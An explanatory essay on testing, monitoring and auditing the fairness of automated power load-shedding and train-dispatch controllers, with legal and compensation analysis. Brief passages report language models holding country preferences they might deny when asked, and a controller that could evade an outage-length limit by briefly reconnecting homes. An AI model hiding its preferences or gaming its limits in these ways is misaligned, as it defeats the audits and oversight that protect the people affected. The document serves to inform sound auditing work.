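A utility can adopt a fair rule and still break it because of bad data, software that only approximates the rule, or a wrong setting. In 2019, a wrong setting disconnected some Scottish customers too early, and a test beforehand might have caught it.

### Before the controller runs

The basic test is to run the controller on many situations and check each plan against every constraint, such as the megawatts required and the longest cut allowed. Somebody other than the controller's designers should write the checking program. If the same person writes both the controller and the checking program, and misreads a cap on each feeder as a cap on each district's average, the check will pass plans that break the rule.

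Replaying past disruptions through the controller shows whom it would have cut off. The records need correcting first. If operators disconnected 300 MW during a shortage, the recorded demand is 300 MW too low, and the controller would respond to a milder shortage than the operators faced. Most utilities also have few severe shortages on record.

Designers can search for bad cases instead of waiting for them to occur. *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (2023) presents MetaOpt, a tool that does this for heuristics, which are quick rules that find a usable answer without guaranteeing the best one. MetaOpt solves one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem computes how the heuristic and a better method would each handle a given input, and the outer problem searches for the input that makes their results differ most.

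*Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain* (2024) gives a small example of the kind of input XPlain finds. Four items fill 1, 49, 51 and 51 per cent of a bin, and the heuristic puts each into the first bin with room. The first two items share a bin, which leaves too little room for either of the others, so the heuristic uses three bins when two would be enough.

On a grid, the search could look for the combination of demand and broken lines that leaves a district without power for the longest time beyond its cap. The designers would have to limit the search to combinations that could occur. They would also need more than the single worst case because, as the XPlain researchers point out, operators cannot easily tell from one example where else a heuristic will fail. A description such as "any cold evening when the northern line is out" is more useful to an operator than one evening's exact demand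 figures.

### When a fast imitation breaks a limit

Some controllers use a neural network to imitate an optimiser, because the network answers in a fraction of the time. But the network only learns to produce numbers close to the optimiser's, and these may break a limit, since the best plan often goes right up to it. Suppose the best plan cuts service to each of ten districts by exactly the 40 per cent the rule allows, and the network's error in each is as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten cuts stay within the cap is 1 in 1,024.

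*Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer* (2026) lists several remedies for outputs that break constraints. Designers can penalise breaches during training, which makes them rarer but does not rule them out. They can also correct the output afterwards, for instance by moving it to the closest plan that meets every constraint. *Optimization Learning* (2025) describes a correction built into the neural network, with one repair step for the balance between supply and demand and another for reserves. If the predicted output is 10 MW short and the generators have 100 MW to spare, a balance repair can raise each generator by a tenth of its spare capacity.

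When the generators have no spare capacity, the repair has to cut power to customers. *Restoring Feasibility in Power Grid Optimization* (2025) keeps these cuts as small as possible, measured either by their sum or by the square root of the sum of their squares. The choice of measure can decide who loses power. Suppose cutting 10 MW in district A would give the grid enough relief, and cuts in district B are about 91% as effective. Minimising the sum takes all 10 MW from A, while minimising the squares takes about 5.5 MW from A and 5 MW from B.

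Repairing a plan can break a sharing rule that the original plan followed. The final check has to come after the last repair and cover the fairness limits as well as the physical ones.

### Warnings and overrides

While the controller is running, a monitor can warn someone of a breach, or a filter can override a decision that would cause one. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) treats these as separate problems because a filter changes the record it evaluates.

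A monitor can check a controller's fairness without knowing how the controller works. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) describes one that follows a single run of an opaque system and estimates how fair the system is, with statistical error bounds. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, present a tool that warns users as soon as a condition they have written is met, such as a gap of more than 10 points between two groups. They tried it on content moderation in the Google Play Store in December 2025. Software handled over 90 per cent of Italian and English cases throughout the month. The share for German often fell below 80 per cent but came close to 100 per cent at weekends, which a monthly average would have hidden.

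FairMon can calculate a rate over a recent period only, and can pull it towards an expected value when there are few cases. Both settings affect which districts trigger a warning. Suppose feeders normally lose power in 5 per cent of shortages, and the monitor gives that figure the weight of 20 shortages. A feeder cut once in two shortages then scores (1 + 1) ÷ (2 + 20), or 9 per cent, instead of 50. One cut ten times in 20 shortages scores 27.5 per cent. This prevents false alarms, but a feeder that really does lose power in half of shortages will go through many before it triggers a warning. A utility with a few shortages a year should also count over several years, since a one-month window would rarely contain two.

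*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes filters that check each decision and overturn as few as possible, or keep the total cost of overturning them as low as possible. The method works backwards from the end of a fixed period, where a record that breaks the limit has an infinite cost and one that meets it adds no cost. At each earlier decision, the shield compares the expected cost of accepting with the cost of overturning. Suppose a district may take one more cut, two shortages remain, and the controller proposes cutting that district now. Choosing another feeder would cost 2 units. If the shield accepts, there is an even chance that it will have to overturn the last decision at a cost of 10 units, an expected cost of 5, so it overturns the current decision.

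This shield meets the limit at the end of the period in every run, even if its forecast of future decisions is wrong. A bad forecast only makes the overrides less efficient. Three other versions repeat the check every period, and their guarantee holds only if enough cases from each group appear. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the same shields, explains that a version that recalculates after each period, using the whole record so far, tends to intervene less often.

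*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes a later design, a shield that overturns the software's decisions at random, with a probability that grows as the record becomes less fair. If the software sends 65 per cent of cuts to one of two equal districts and the target is half, the shield ends up overturning about 15 per cent of decisions. The district's share of cuts then converges on the target, provided the software's tendency stays the same. If the tendency changes, for example after retraining, the shield can only keep the share within a range.

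The short-term guarantee suits systems that make many decisions. For a target of half and a tolerance of 10 points either way, the general formula gives a chance of at most 2 × e^(−t/3,200) of being outside that range after t decisions. That limit falls below 5 per cent only after about 11,800 decisions, or 59 years for a utility that disconnects 200 feeders a year. The formula is very cautious, and the designers calculate the early risk exactly instead, but any such guarantee applies only after a burn-in period. A shield with a fixed deadline better suits a winter with 20 shortages.

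These shields were designed for yes-or-no decisions about individuals. A bank can overrule its software and approve one loan without refusing another, but a grid operator that spares one feeder has to disconnect another. A shield for a grid must therefore propose a swap, which may be impossible if the only other feeders serve hospitals.

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) tests an override on a simulated day of load shedding. The ordinary controller minimised a weighted cost that put customers with medical or accessibility needs at a disadvantage. When that disadvantage exceeded a cap, or these customers came close to a minimum level of service, a fallback rule took over.

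| | Ordinary controller | With override |
|---|---|---|
| Energy lost by protected customers (MWh) | 49.7 | 14.2 |
| Energy lost by other customers (MWh) | 26.8 | 62.3 |
| Total (MWh) | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| Disparity ratio | 5.61 | 0.69 |

The ratios fit a comparison of losses relative to each group's size, with the protected group about a third as large as the other. The data are synthetic, and the researchers held the total constant and chose an unfair baseline. The test shows that an override can shift a loss from one group to the other, but not what drawbacks this would have on a real network.

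### Sixty disconnections instead of forty

After a season of cuts, an auditor should start from the raw log of which feeders went off, when they came back, who ordered each cut and why, and how many customers each feeder served. The utility's summaries already reflect its choices about what to count.

Suppose a district has 20 per cent of a utility's customers. Out of 200 disconnections in a year it took 60, where its share would be 40. To see whether a fair rule could produce this by chance, the auditor needs the standard deviation, which measures how far such a count usually strays from its average. For n independent disconnections, each with probability p of falling on the district, it is

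√(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(200 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 5.7

The excess of 20 is about 3.5 standard deviations, which would be strong evidence of an unfair rule if the utility had chosen each of the 200 disconnections separately. But if they came in 20 shortages, and the utility cut ten feeders in a single district each time, it made only 20 separate choices and the evidence is weaker.

| | 200 independent disconnections | 20 events, each in one district |
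|---|---|---|
| Number in the district | 60 | 6 |
| Number expected | 40 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Excess, in standard deviations | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Chance of at least this excess under a fair rule | about 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 5 |

Most real logs fall in between. If disconnections come in groups of m, and r measures how alike the members of a group are, from 0 to 1, then a log of n disconnections carries as much information as n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent cases. With groups of ten and r at 0.3, the 200 disconnections count as 54, and the excess is 1.8 standard deviations. The loss can be large. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes a dataset from another field whose 25,028 rows, drawn from 500 questions, carried about as much information as 812 to 1,300 independent rows.

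The test only helps to decide whether the rule is likely to cut the district's power so often again. Whatever the result, the district has already lost power 60 times, and a utility that keeps a running record of past cuts should move it down the list for future ones.

### How long an audit must run

If the district's true share of events is 30 per cent instead of 20, the excess, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the number of events. On average it reaches two standard deviations after 64 events, or just over three years at 20 events a year. Even then, the auditor would miss the problem about half the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, the auditor needs about 140 events, or seven years.

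Few regulators can wait that long, and checking every month against the same threshold raises the chance of a false alarm. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses a method that allows continuous checking. The auditor starts with an imaginary fortune of 1 and repeatedly bets that the rule is unfair, at odds that give no expected gain if it is fair. In the example, the fortune could grow by half each time an event hits the district and shrink by an eighth each time one does not. Under a fair rule, each event multiplies the fortune on average by 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, so the fortune has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check after every event, and stop and report if the fortune reaches 20.

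After 20 events, six of them in the district, the fortune is only 1.8. An auditor who wrongly treated the 200 disconnections as independent would calculate a fortune of 280. If the district's true share is 30 per cent, the fortune takes about 106 events to reach 20.

A utility that sheds load twice in a decade has too few events to test whether its controller follows the rule, so its regulator has to examine the list of feeders and run the controller on thousands of simulated shortages.

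The threshold for concern also has to be set locally. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) simulated cities where decisions were fair but people and circumstances clustered by area, which is enough to produce a gap between groups. As the cities grew from 400 to 1,600 people, random variation within a city halved, but the gap still varied almost as much from one fair city to another. A limit borrowed from another city can therefore misjudge the local rule, and collecting more data does not fix this. An auditor can instead replay the utility's own shortages many times with a neutral rule, such as drawing at random among the feeders it could have cut, and count how often a gap as large as the real one appears.

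Close verdicts can change easily even when nothing about the decisions does. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran the same models under different numerical settings, such as arithmetic precision. Verdicts changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the uncertainty range around a gap included the pass mark, and in none of the 43 where it did not. An audit should be able to return "undecided" as well as pass or fail.

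### Software with no written weights

An auditor can read the weights in an optimiser's formula, but a controller that has learned from practice has no such formula to read. Neither does a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions and follow written instructions. Some companies use language models as agents, which take actions as well as giving advice.

Asking the software about its priorities is unreliable. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), researchers gave language models many choices between outcomes and worked out how much the models valued each outcome relative to the others. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. Asked directly, the same model might deny preferring one country's people to another's. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026), models also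 set different compensation for a one-hour delay depending on the country, and some changed their answers with the wording of the question.

An auditor can learn more about how a controller weights passengers from its choices than from answers to questions about the weights. In the ten-train example, a controller that adds up passenger-minutes cancels the late train once that train holds up more than 600 people. The auditor can raise the number of people held up step by step and note when the software cancels the train. If the threshold is 600 when the late train serves one suburb and 900 when it serves another, the software is giving the second suburb's passengers 1.5 times as much weight as the first's.

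A paired test changes only the place or group between two versions of a case. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) used this method to test how five language models triage emergency patients. They gave each model two versions of each of 9,346 cases from a Boston emergency department, differing only in the patient's gender and first name, and asked it to rate urgency from 1 to 5. The two ratings differed in 9.9 to 43.8 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. Every model exceeded the 5 per cent limit that Young and Matthews had set.

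A model may change its rating because it is inconsistent rather than biased. Nemotron-3-Super changed its rating most often, but nearly as often in one direction as in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman less urgent 2.15 times as often as it did the man, but its ratings matched later hospital admission about equally well for both sexes. An audit that compared only group averages would therefore have missed the bias.

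Hiding the patient's name, age and gender cut Gemini-3-Flash's rate of changed ratings from 11.7 to 0.5 per cent, about the same as when it rated the same case twice. DeepSeek's bias also disappeared, but part of it came back when the researchers left the age in.

Results also depend on how a hospital uses the model. Young and Matthews found that asking for step-by-step reasoning made all five models agree less with human triage and made four of them less consistent. But *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) found that step-by-step reasoning reduced or removed bias. An auditor therefore has to test the exact model and instructions the operator will use, and retest after either changes.

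The method can also extend to human dispatchers. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025), researchers trained a language model to copy a hospital's triage decisions, then gave it male and female versions of each case. The reliability of such an audit depends on how closely the model copies the human decisions.

A paired test detects software that reacts to a label, such as a district's name. But on a power grid, much of the inequality comes from where a feeder sits and what else is on it. Austin's automated system in 2021 would probably have passed a paired test, since swapping two districts' names would have changed nothing on its list. To find that kind of bias, the auditor has to change the list, for example by removing one exemption at a time to see who then loses power.

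### Language models sharing out scarce goods

Few utilities would let a language model switch off a district, but planners may already ask one to rank districts for cuts or draft a rota. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a similar task. Each model assigned a series of jobs to 12 smaller language models of unequal ability. Giving the work to the most able produced more per unit of cost but left the others with little to do.

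| Who chooses the recipient | Equality (1 is equal) | Return on cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (the best-scoring model) | 0.59 | 53.9 |
| GPT-5 on its high setting (the worst-scoring) | 0.42 | 44.3 |
| A rule that picks whoever has had the fewest jobs | 0.96 | 38.9 |
| A rule that favours the best performers | 0.25 | 122.2 |
| A random draw | 0.82 | 33.8 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models favour efficiency and accept severe inequality. Comparison with simple rules suggests that the models gave up equality for little gain in efficiency. GPT-5 achieved less than half the equality of the fewest-jobs rule, with a return only slightly higher and far below that of the efficient rule. The fewest-jobs rule also beat all 20 models on the benchmark's combined score for efficiency and equality. One reason may be that the models had access to only the last three rounds, while the rule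 used a full count of jobs. A rota that depends on past cuts also needs a full count of them.

Afane, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?*, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to divide 1,000 lead-testing kits among the neighbourhoods of each of three American cities. Accuracy averaged 0.46, and the best result, from ChatGPT 5 Deep Research, was 0.66. The models often overlooked West Englewood in Chicago, one of the neighbourhoods with the most lead poisoning. Afane and colleagues measured accuracy against their own priority score, so a model could score lower because it weighed needs differently. But some errors were clear mistakes, such as relying on outdated data.

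Inconsistency can be worse than error, because nobody can explain the result to those who lose out. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had two models each rank real homeless households in St. Louis by vulnerability twice. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement between two runs of the same model ranged from 0.03 to 0.48. The rankings had almost nothing in common with the city's official scores. These were small models from 2024, and newer ones may be steadier, but the researchers chose models they could run without sending confidential data outside. A utility with medical registers would face the same restriction.

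More capable models do not necessarily share people's views on fairness. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) presented the same divisions of goods to 150 people and a range of models. The models matched individual people's answers 55 to 67 per cent of the time, and the recent GPT-5.6 Terra did worse than the much smaller Phi-4. The models' answers also favoured stricter equality than people's did.

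*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) compares how people and models decide which of two patients should get a kidney when one has a habit, such as heavy drinking, that may have contributed to the illness. About 68 per cent of people chose the other patient. Models that reason before answering did this 9 per cent of the time and mostly chose at random, although they agreed that the patient with the habit was responsible for it. Many ethicists would side with the models. The difficulty for an operator is that the software applies a rule nobody at the company chose.

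The rule may also ignore local circumstances. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models by asking them to divide social budgets for Spain and Germany. The models had consistent preferences but responded little to the differences between the two countries.

An operator can limit the damage by narrowing what the model decides. Hosseini and Khanna (2025) found in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* that some models behave very differently when they choose from a list of options instead of coming up with a division themselves. An optimiser could therefore draw up several plans that all meet the sharing rule, and the model could recommend one.

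*Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (2026) describes a simulated local energy market in which a language model sets policy from time to time and a separate program checks the resulting power flows. If voltages or lines would exceed their limits, the program scales everyone's flows down by the same factor until they fit. This guarantees that no physical limit is broken, and violations appeared when the program was removed. It does not make the policy fair, so the sharing rule would need its own check at the same point.

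### Figures outside the objective

When a regulator judges a controller by the same number the software minimises, that number will improve whether or not passengers are better off. In Britain, removing trains from the timetable the evening before reduced the recorded number of cancellations, but passengers still lost those trains. An audit should include measures that the software does not optimise, and the regulator can change some of them from year to year.

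A controller that may not leave a home off for more than four hours can get around the limit by reconnecting it for one minute and disconnecting it again. Counting two cuts as one unless the power was on for at least an hour in between would prevent this. The denominators used to calculate cancellation and outage rates also need care. A railway should measure cancellations against a timetable it fixed months earlier, and a utility should count all its customers, including those on exempt feeders, so that adding an exemption does not change the denominator.

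The best safeguard is to follow a random sample of the people who lost service until they have it back. The log may record that a cancelled train's passengers had another train 20 minutes later, but not that it was full or that their last bus had gone. A feeder can be back on while a blown fuse leaves part of a street dark. If one in ten stranded passengers gets home more than two hours late, a sample of 200 would include about 20 of them, give or take four. The auditor should draw those 200 from many different events, because people cut off in the same event tend to have similar outcomes, so 200 disconnections in 20 events give far less information than 200 independent ones.

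### People missing from the records

Utilities and railways rarely know their customers' race, income or disabilities, so auditors usually rely on census figures for each area. This can understate the gap between groups. Suppose minority residents have a 30 per cent chance of losing power and other residents 10 per cent. In an area where 70 per cent of residents belong to a minority, the average chance is 24 per cent. In an area where 30 per cent do, the average is 16 per cent. Comparing the two areas gives a ratio of 1.5, although the true ratio between the groups is 3. Smaller areas help reduce this error, as do maps that show which homes each feeder serves.

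Collecting the missing facts raises privacy concerns. Baumeister and colleagues note that fairness monitoring often depends on sensitive personal data, and they want to add privacy guarantees to their tool. A utility could send its log to a statistics office that already holds the data and get back only totals for each group. Results for small groups would still be unreliable. *Same Model, Different People* requires at least 100 records before it compares how often a model selects people from different groups, but some of its error rates are based on only 31 or 43 cases.

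Blank answers can also affect the decision itself. In the St. Louis study, leaving a question unanswered was among the strongest influences on several of the rankings, raising a household's place in some runs and lowering it in others. A controller should treat an unknown medical need as unknown. An auditor can test this by deleting the medical-need entry for a sample of homes and checking whether their place in the order changes.

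Comparing census areas is least useful for checking how cuts affect disabled people, because they live in almost every area. The comparison doesn't show how people who use a ventilator at home fared during a power cut. To find out, a utility has to contact a sample of the households on its medical register after each long outage, and ask clinics and equipment suppliers to help it reach those who never registered.

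## Deciding who sets the rule and what is owed to those cut off

An audit can show that a controller followed its rule, but not who had the right to choose the rule. At many utilities and railways, nobody formally chose it. Engineers kept a list of feeders to cut, and dispatchers learned on the job which late trains to give up. Software turns those habits into numbers that somebody has to approve, and no single body should make all the decisions that follow.

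| Decision | When | Who is best placed to take it |
|---|---|---|
| How much a heavy loss counts against many small ones | Years ahead | A body the public can hold to account, because this is a judgement of value |
| Which feeders or trains to protect | Months ahead | The operator proposes, because it knows the network, and the regulator approves |
| Whether to override the controller | Minutes | Control room staff |
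| How to explain a cut | Days afterwards | The operator, whoever supplied the software |
| Who pays | Weeks afterwards | Whoever could have avoided the cut or shared it better |

Control room staff need protection if they are to act in time. After the 2003 blackout, the US-Canada task force recommended shielding operators from liability and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines. That is sensible, but people who lose power then need someone else to answer for the guidelines. This has been hard in Texas, where the state supreme court ruled in June 2023 that the grid operator, ERCOT, has sovereign immunity, so families harmed in the 2021 cuts cannot sue it for damages.

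### Where to set the weights

In Lahore the electricity company set the rule with local government, apparently without any standard. An operator knows its network and can correct a bad setting within days. It also has its own interests, such as bonuses tied to punctuality or a wish to keep its largest customers happy.

A regulator is further from those interests. When California's CPUC refused to exempt hot areas from rotating outages, it had the utilities' temperature data and gave its reasons publicly, so anyone could dispute them. But companies can afford to argue before a regulator for years, and passengers mostly can't. ORR's dispute with the British rail industry over what counts as a cancellation was unresolved well over a year after ORR asked for a solution.

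Legislatures have the best claim to impose losses on people, and they can bind every company at once, as Texas did when it required large new customers to accept disconnection. But they tend to write rules in response to a particular disaster, and a weight fixed in a statute is slow to change if it strands the wrong people.

Public deliberation is rarer. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides what treatments the health service in England should fund, used to consult a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public. In 2008 it asked them whether severe illness should count for more, and most said yes. Since 2022 NICE has multiplied the benefit of treatments for the most severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7. Officials at NICE chose those figures, largely to keep total spending about the same as under an older rule for patients near the end of life.

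A panel could do more if it had a question about people instead of a coefficient. In the ten-train example, cancelling the late train costs its 60 passengers an extra 2,400 minutes in all and saves everyone behind it 4 minutes. If each minute lost by the 60 counts w times, the software cancels once the number of people held up exceeds

2,400 × w ÷ 4 = 600 × w

A panel that would cancel the train only if doing so spared at least 3,000 people has therefore chosen a weight of 5. Panel members will disagree, and a small panel may not include anyone who regularly gets stranded, so the regulator should publish the spread of answers along with the figure it adopts.

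The most defensible arrangement gives each body the task it does well. The legislature names the concerns, such as danger to life, that no weight may override, and requires operators to publish their rules. The regulator sets the weight after hearing from a panel, and the operator applies it to its own trains or feeders.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Their suppliers have to manage risks, check data for bias, build in automatic logs and make human oversight possible. Annex III's list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in running road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, but it does not include railways.

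*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. The Act now defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software used only for matters such as performance optimisation or service efficiency does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Software that decides how much load to shed to save the grid should fit that definition. Software that only picks which feeders to cut is harder to classify. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (May 2026) include AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution or shutdown. They exclude software that forecasts demand, or that warns the control room of a coming outage and lets staff decide. They also cover only operators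 that a member state has designated as critical, so the same program could be high-risk at one utility and not at its neighbour.

The draft's closest example to a controller that decides who gains and who loses is a traffic-light system that gives some road users priority over others. The Commission treats this system as high-risk because a fault could cause collisions or block ambulances, and does not consider the delay to everyone else. A grid controller can disconnect the same poor district in every shortage without malfunctioning, so a law built around failure may do little to prevent this.

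Under the EU AI Act, people who lose power also get fewer rights than people affected by other high-risk systems. Someone refused a loan or a school place on the basis of such a system can ask for an explanation of its role, but this right excludes critical infrastructure, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. The Act also requires some users of high-risk AI to assess its effect on fundamental rights, with the same exclusion. Anyone who thinks an operator or supplier has broken the Act can still complain to the national market surveillance authority, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*.

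Data protection law gives people a separate right against significant decisions that software makes on its own using their personal data. Switching off a whole feeder hardly fits that description, but using a register of medical needs to choose which homes to disconnect might.

The Act's main duties almost certainly do not apply to rail dispatching. Railways can be covered through Annex I, which lists EU product laws, and Spain's AI supervisor AESIA includes them there. But the rail law is in Section B of that annex, to which only a handful of the Act's articles apply. The other duties apply to railway products only if the EU writes them into its rail rules. To be covered this way, software must also be a safety component, or itself a product under those laws, and need an outside safety assessment. ADA-PMB, the German dispatching assistant, would probably not qualify, because it recommends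 an order of trains that a signaller then checks for safety. Parts of it may not even be AI in the legal sense, since the Commission's 2025 guidance on the definition excludes some established methods of mathematical optimisation.

The July amendment also moved the dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including electricity and road traffic (previously 2 August 2026) |
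| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems under the product laws in Annex I (previously 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other systems already in service when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a private utility that installs a load-shedding controller in autumn 2027 and leaves its design unchanged may never have to comply.

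One change in the amendment helps auditors by letting operators and suppliers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias in AI systems that are not high-risk. They may do this only where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards, and they are not obliged to check these systems for bias.

### Equality law and the approval of plans

The AI Act does not apply in Britain, where equality law has more bearing on these choices. Under section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, public authorities must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty covers characteristics such as age, disability and race. It also binds private companies when they carry out public functions, though it is open to argument whether running a local grid counts as a public function.

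In 2020 the Court of Appeal applied the duty to software, ruling that South Wales Police had breached it by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the program was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept its training data secret, but the court did not accept that as an excuse. A public railway that buys a dispatching controller should expect a court to reject the same excuse if the vendor withholds the controller's weights.

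The section 149 duty concerns how an authority decides. A regulator that studies the effect of a disconnection list on disabled people, and approves the list anyway for good reasons, may well have complied. Poverty isn't a protected characteristic, so a list that falls mainly on poor districts raises no issue under section 149 unless those districts also differ in, say, race or age. In Scotland and Wales, certain public bodies must also consider socio-economic disadvantage when they make strategic decisions.

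A different part of the Act applies to any company that serves the public. A neutral rule is unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the company cannot show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. If a railway's rule is to cancel the emptiest train, and disabled passengers rely on those trains to avoid crowding, the railway would have to show that the gain in punctuality justified the disadvantage to them and that no milder rule would have worked.

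Under the EU's electricity emergency code, Regulation (EU) 2017/2196, each transmission operator writes a plan for defending the grid and sends it to the national regulator. The regulator approves the list of high-priority users, or the principles for choosing them, and the terms for disconnecting and reconnecting them, unless national law already settles these. The code does not require the regulator to approve the order in which ordinary feeders are disconnected. Because every exemption lengthens the cuts for everyone else, a regulator ought to review the exemptions and the feeder order together.

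### What passengers and customers receive

Rail passengers in the EU have a right to part of their fare back under Regulation (EU) 2021/782. Most British train companies run a more generous scheme called Delay Repay.

| Delay on arrival | EU minimum | Delay Repay |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 29 minutes | Nothing | 25% of the single fare |
| 30 to 59 minutes | Nothing | 50% |
| 60 to 119 minutes | 25% | 100% |
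| 2 hours or more | 50% | 100%, including the return half of a return ticket |

Delay Repay applies whatever the cause of the delay. Under the EU rules, a railway owes no compensation if the delay results from extreme weather, people on the track or similar events outside its control, though strikes by its own staff do not exempt it. Suppose a storm delays one train and a dispatcher cancels another to make room. The railway could blame the storm for both, but it chose which passengers would lose their train, and the exemption should not cover that choice.

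The EU rules also require help on the day, including meals, a hotel if passengers are stranded overnight, and a choice between a refund and another way to travel. If the railway has not told passengers their options within 100 minutes, they can book another train, coach or bus themselves and claim back the necessary cost. For someone who can't afford a taxi, help on the day is worth more than a payment a month later.

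Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, sets guaranteed standards for power cuts with the consent of a minister, according to Ofgem (2009). The local network company pays customers when it misses a standard, and the sums rise each year with inflation. In normal weather, a company generally has 12 hours to restore power before it owes anything. For deliberate rotating cuts, customers are paid only if their power is off for more than 24 hours without a break, and in 2026 a household gets £100 and a business £195, according to the network company SSEN.

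That condition excludes nearly every rotating cut. The companies say they aim to keep the total below 24 hours in any one emergency. A household that lost power for three hours in every six during a ten-day shortage would be without it for 120 hours and receive nothing. National Grid, which runs local networks in the Midlands, south-west England and South Wales, also pays £100 to customers who lose power for three hours or more on four occasions in a year. But this covers only problems on its own network, so cuts caused by a national shortage of generation do not qualify.

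Storm payments increase the longer the power is off, but payments for rotating cuts do not. GTC, a company that runs smaller networks, set out its April 2024 terms in its *Notice of Rights* (2024). Customers hit by the worst category of storm got £85 after 48 hours and £45 for each further six hours, up to £2,165, so four days without power would have brought £445. The same four days in a failed rota would bring a single payment, even though the company chose whom to disconnect.

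People cut off by automatic relays may have no claim to compensation, because their power usually returns within the hour. After Britain's blackout in August 2019, the owners of the gas power station and the offshore wind farm each agreed to pay £4.5 million, and two local network companies paid £1.5 million between them for starting to reconnect customers without permission. The money went to Ofgem's redress fund. It would have come to less than £10.50 each if divided among the customers who lost power.

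### If the winners could pay the losers

Economists have an argument for concentrating losses on a few users without compensating them. Under a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, a change is an improvement if those who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still come out ahead.

In the city with 20 districts of 1,000 homes, the utility can disconnect one district for 48 hours or every district for 3. If each hour without power costs a home £5, disconnecting one district saves the other 19,000 homes £15 each and costs the homes in that district an extra £225 each, for 45 more hours without power. The cut passes the test because, if every spared home paid about £12, the disconnected district would be fully compensated and each spared home would still be about £3 better off.

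The economist Amartya Sen put the basic objection as a dilemma. If the winners do compensate the losers, nobody needs to test whether they could, because the result already shows that no one is worse off. If they don't, it is hard to see why the losers should take comfort from knowing that the winners could have paid them.

The result also depends heavily on the £5 figure. If the 45 extra hours are worth more than £6.33 each to the people without power, the winners can no longer cover the loss, and the fortieth hour of a freezing weekend is surely worse than the third. Another flaw in values based on what people would pay is that poor households can't offer much to keep the power on, so they are the cheapest to cut off under the test.

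Actually paying compensation moves part of the loss to people who can bear it more easily and gives the operator a reason to avoid causing it. But being paid isn't the same as consenting. Customers who sign a contract to reduce their use in an emergency have agreed a price, while a household on a feeder receives whatever sum the regulator has fixed. If that sum were £100, the household in the example would recover less than half of its £225 loss.

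Money cannot make up for some losses. It does nothing for a person who has died of cold, and a passenger who missed a parent's last hours would not consider a full refund enough. Compensation is suitable for a spoiled evening or a freezer of ruined food. Where a cut endangers life, the operator has to prevent the loss and should not be allowed to pay compensation instead.

### What a charge does to the controller

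The controller's objective function can also include payments, so that stranding people counts as a cost. In the ten-train example, suppose a minute of delay is valued at 17.5 pence and everyone on the late train paid £10.

| | Late train runs | Late train cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Value of passengers' time | £840 | £630 |
| Delay Repay | £150 | £600 |
| Total | £990 | £1,230 |

The controller cancels the train unless it counts the payments. An economist might object that this counts the same hour twice, once as time and once as money. The objection is fair if the minutes already measure the harm properly. But if one long wait is worse than the same number of minutes spread across many people, counting the payment roughly adjusts for that.

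Compensation based on the fare is a very rough weight for passengers' losses. The controller runs the train only if the fare is above £4.67, so it would still leave behind passengers on a cheap local service. Children and pensioners travelling free would add nothing to the compensation bill. If half the passengers never claim and the railway enters only what it expects to pay out, the fare has to exceed £9.33. A flat charge for each stranded passenger avoids these problems, and in this case any charge above £3.50 a head would make the controller run the train.

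A charge that starts at a threshold invites the controller to stop just short of it. The British payment for rotating cuts would have this effect on the 20 districts, again at £5 an hour:

| | One district off for 48 hours | Two districts off for 24 hours each | Every district off for 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of hours lost | £240,000 | £240,000 | £300,000 |
| Payments at £100 a home | £100,000 | None | None |
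| Total | £340,000 | £240,000 | £300,000 |

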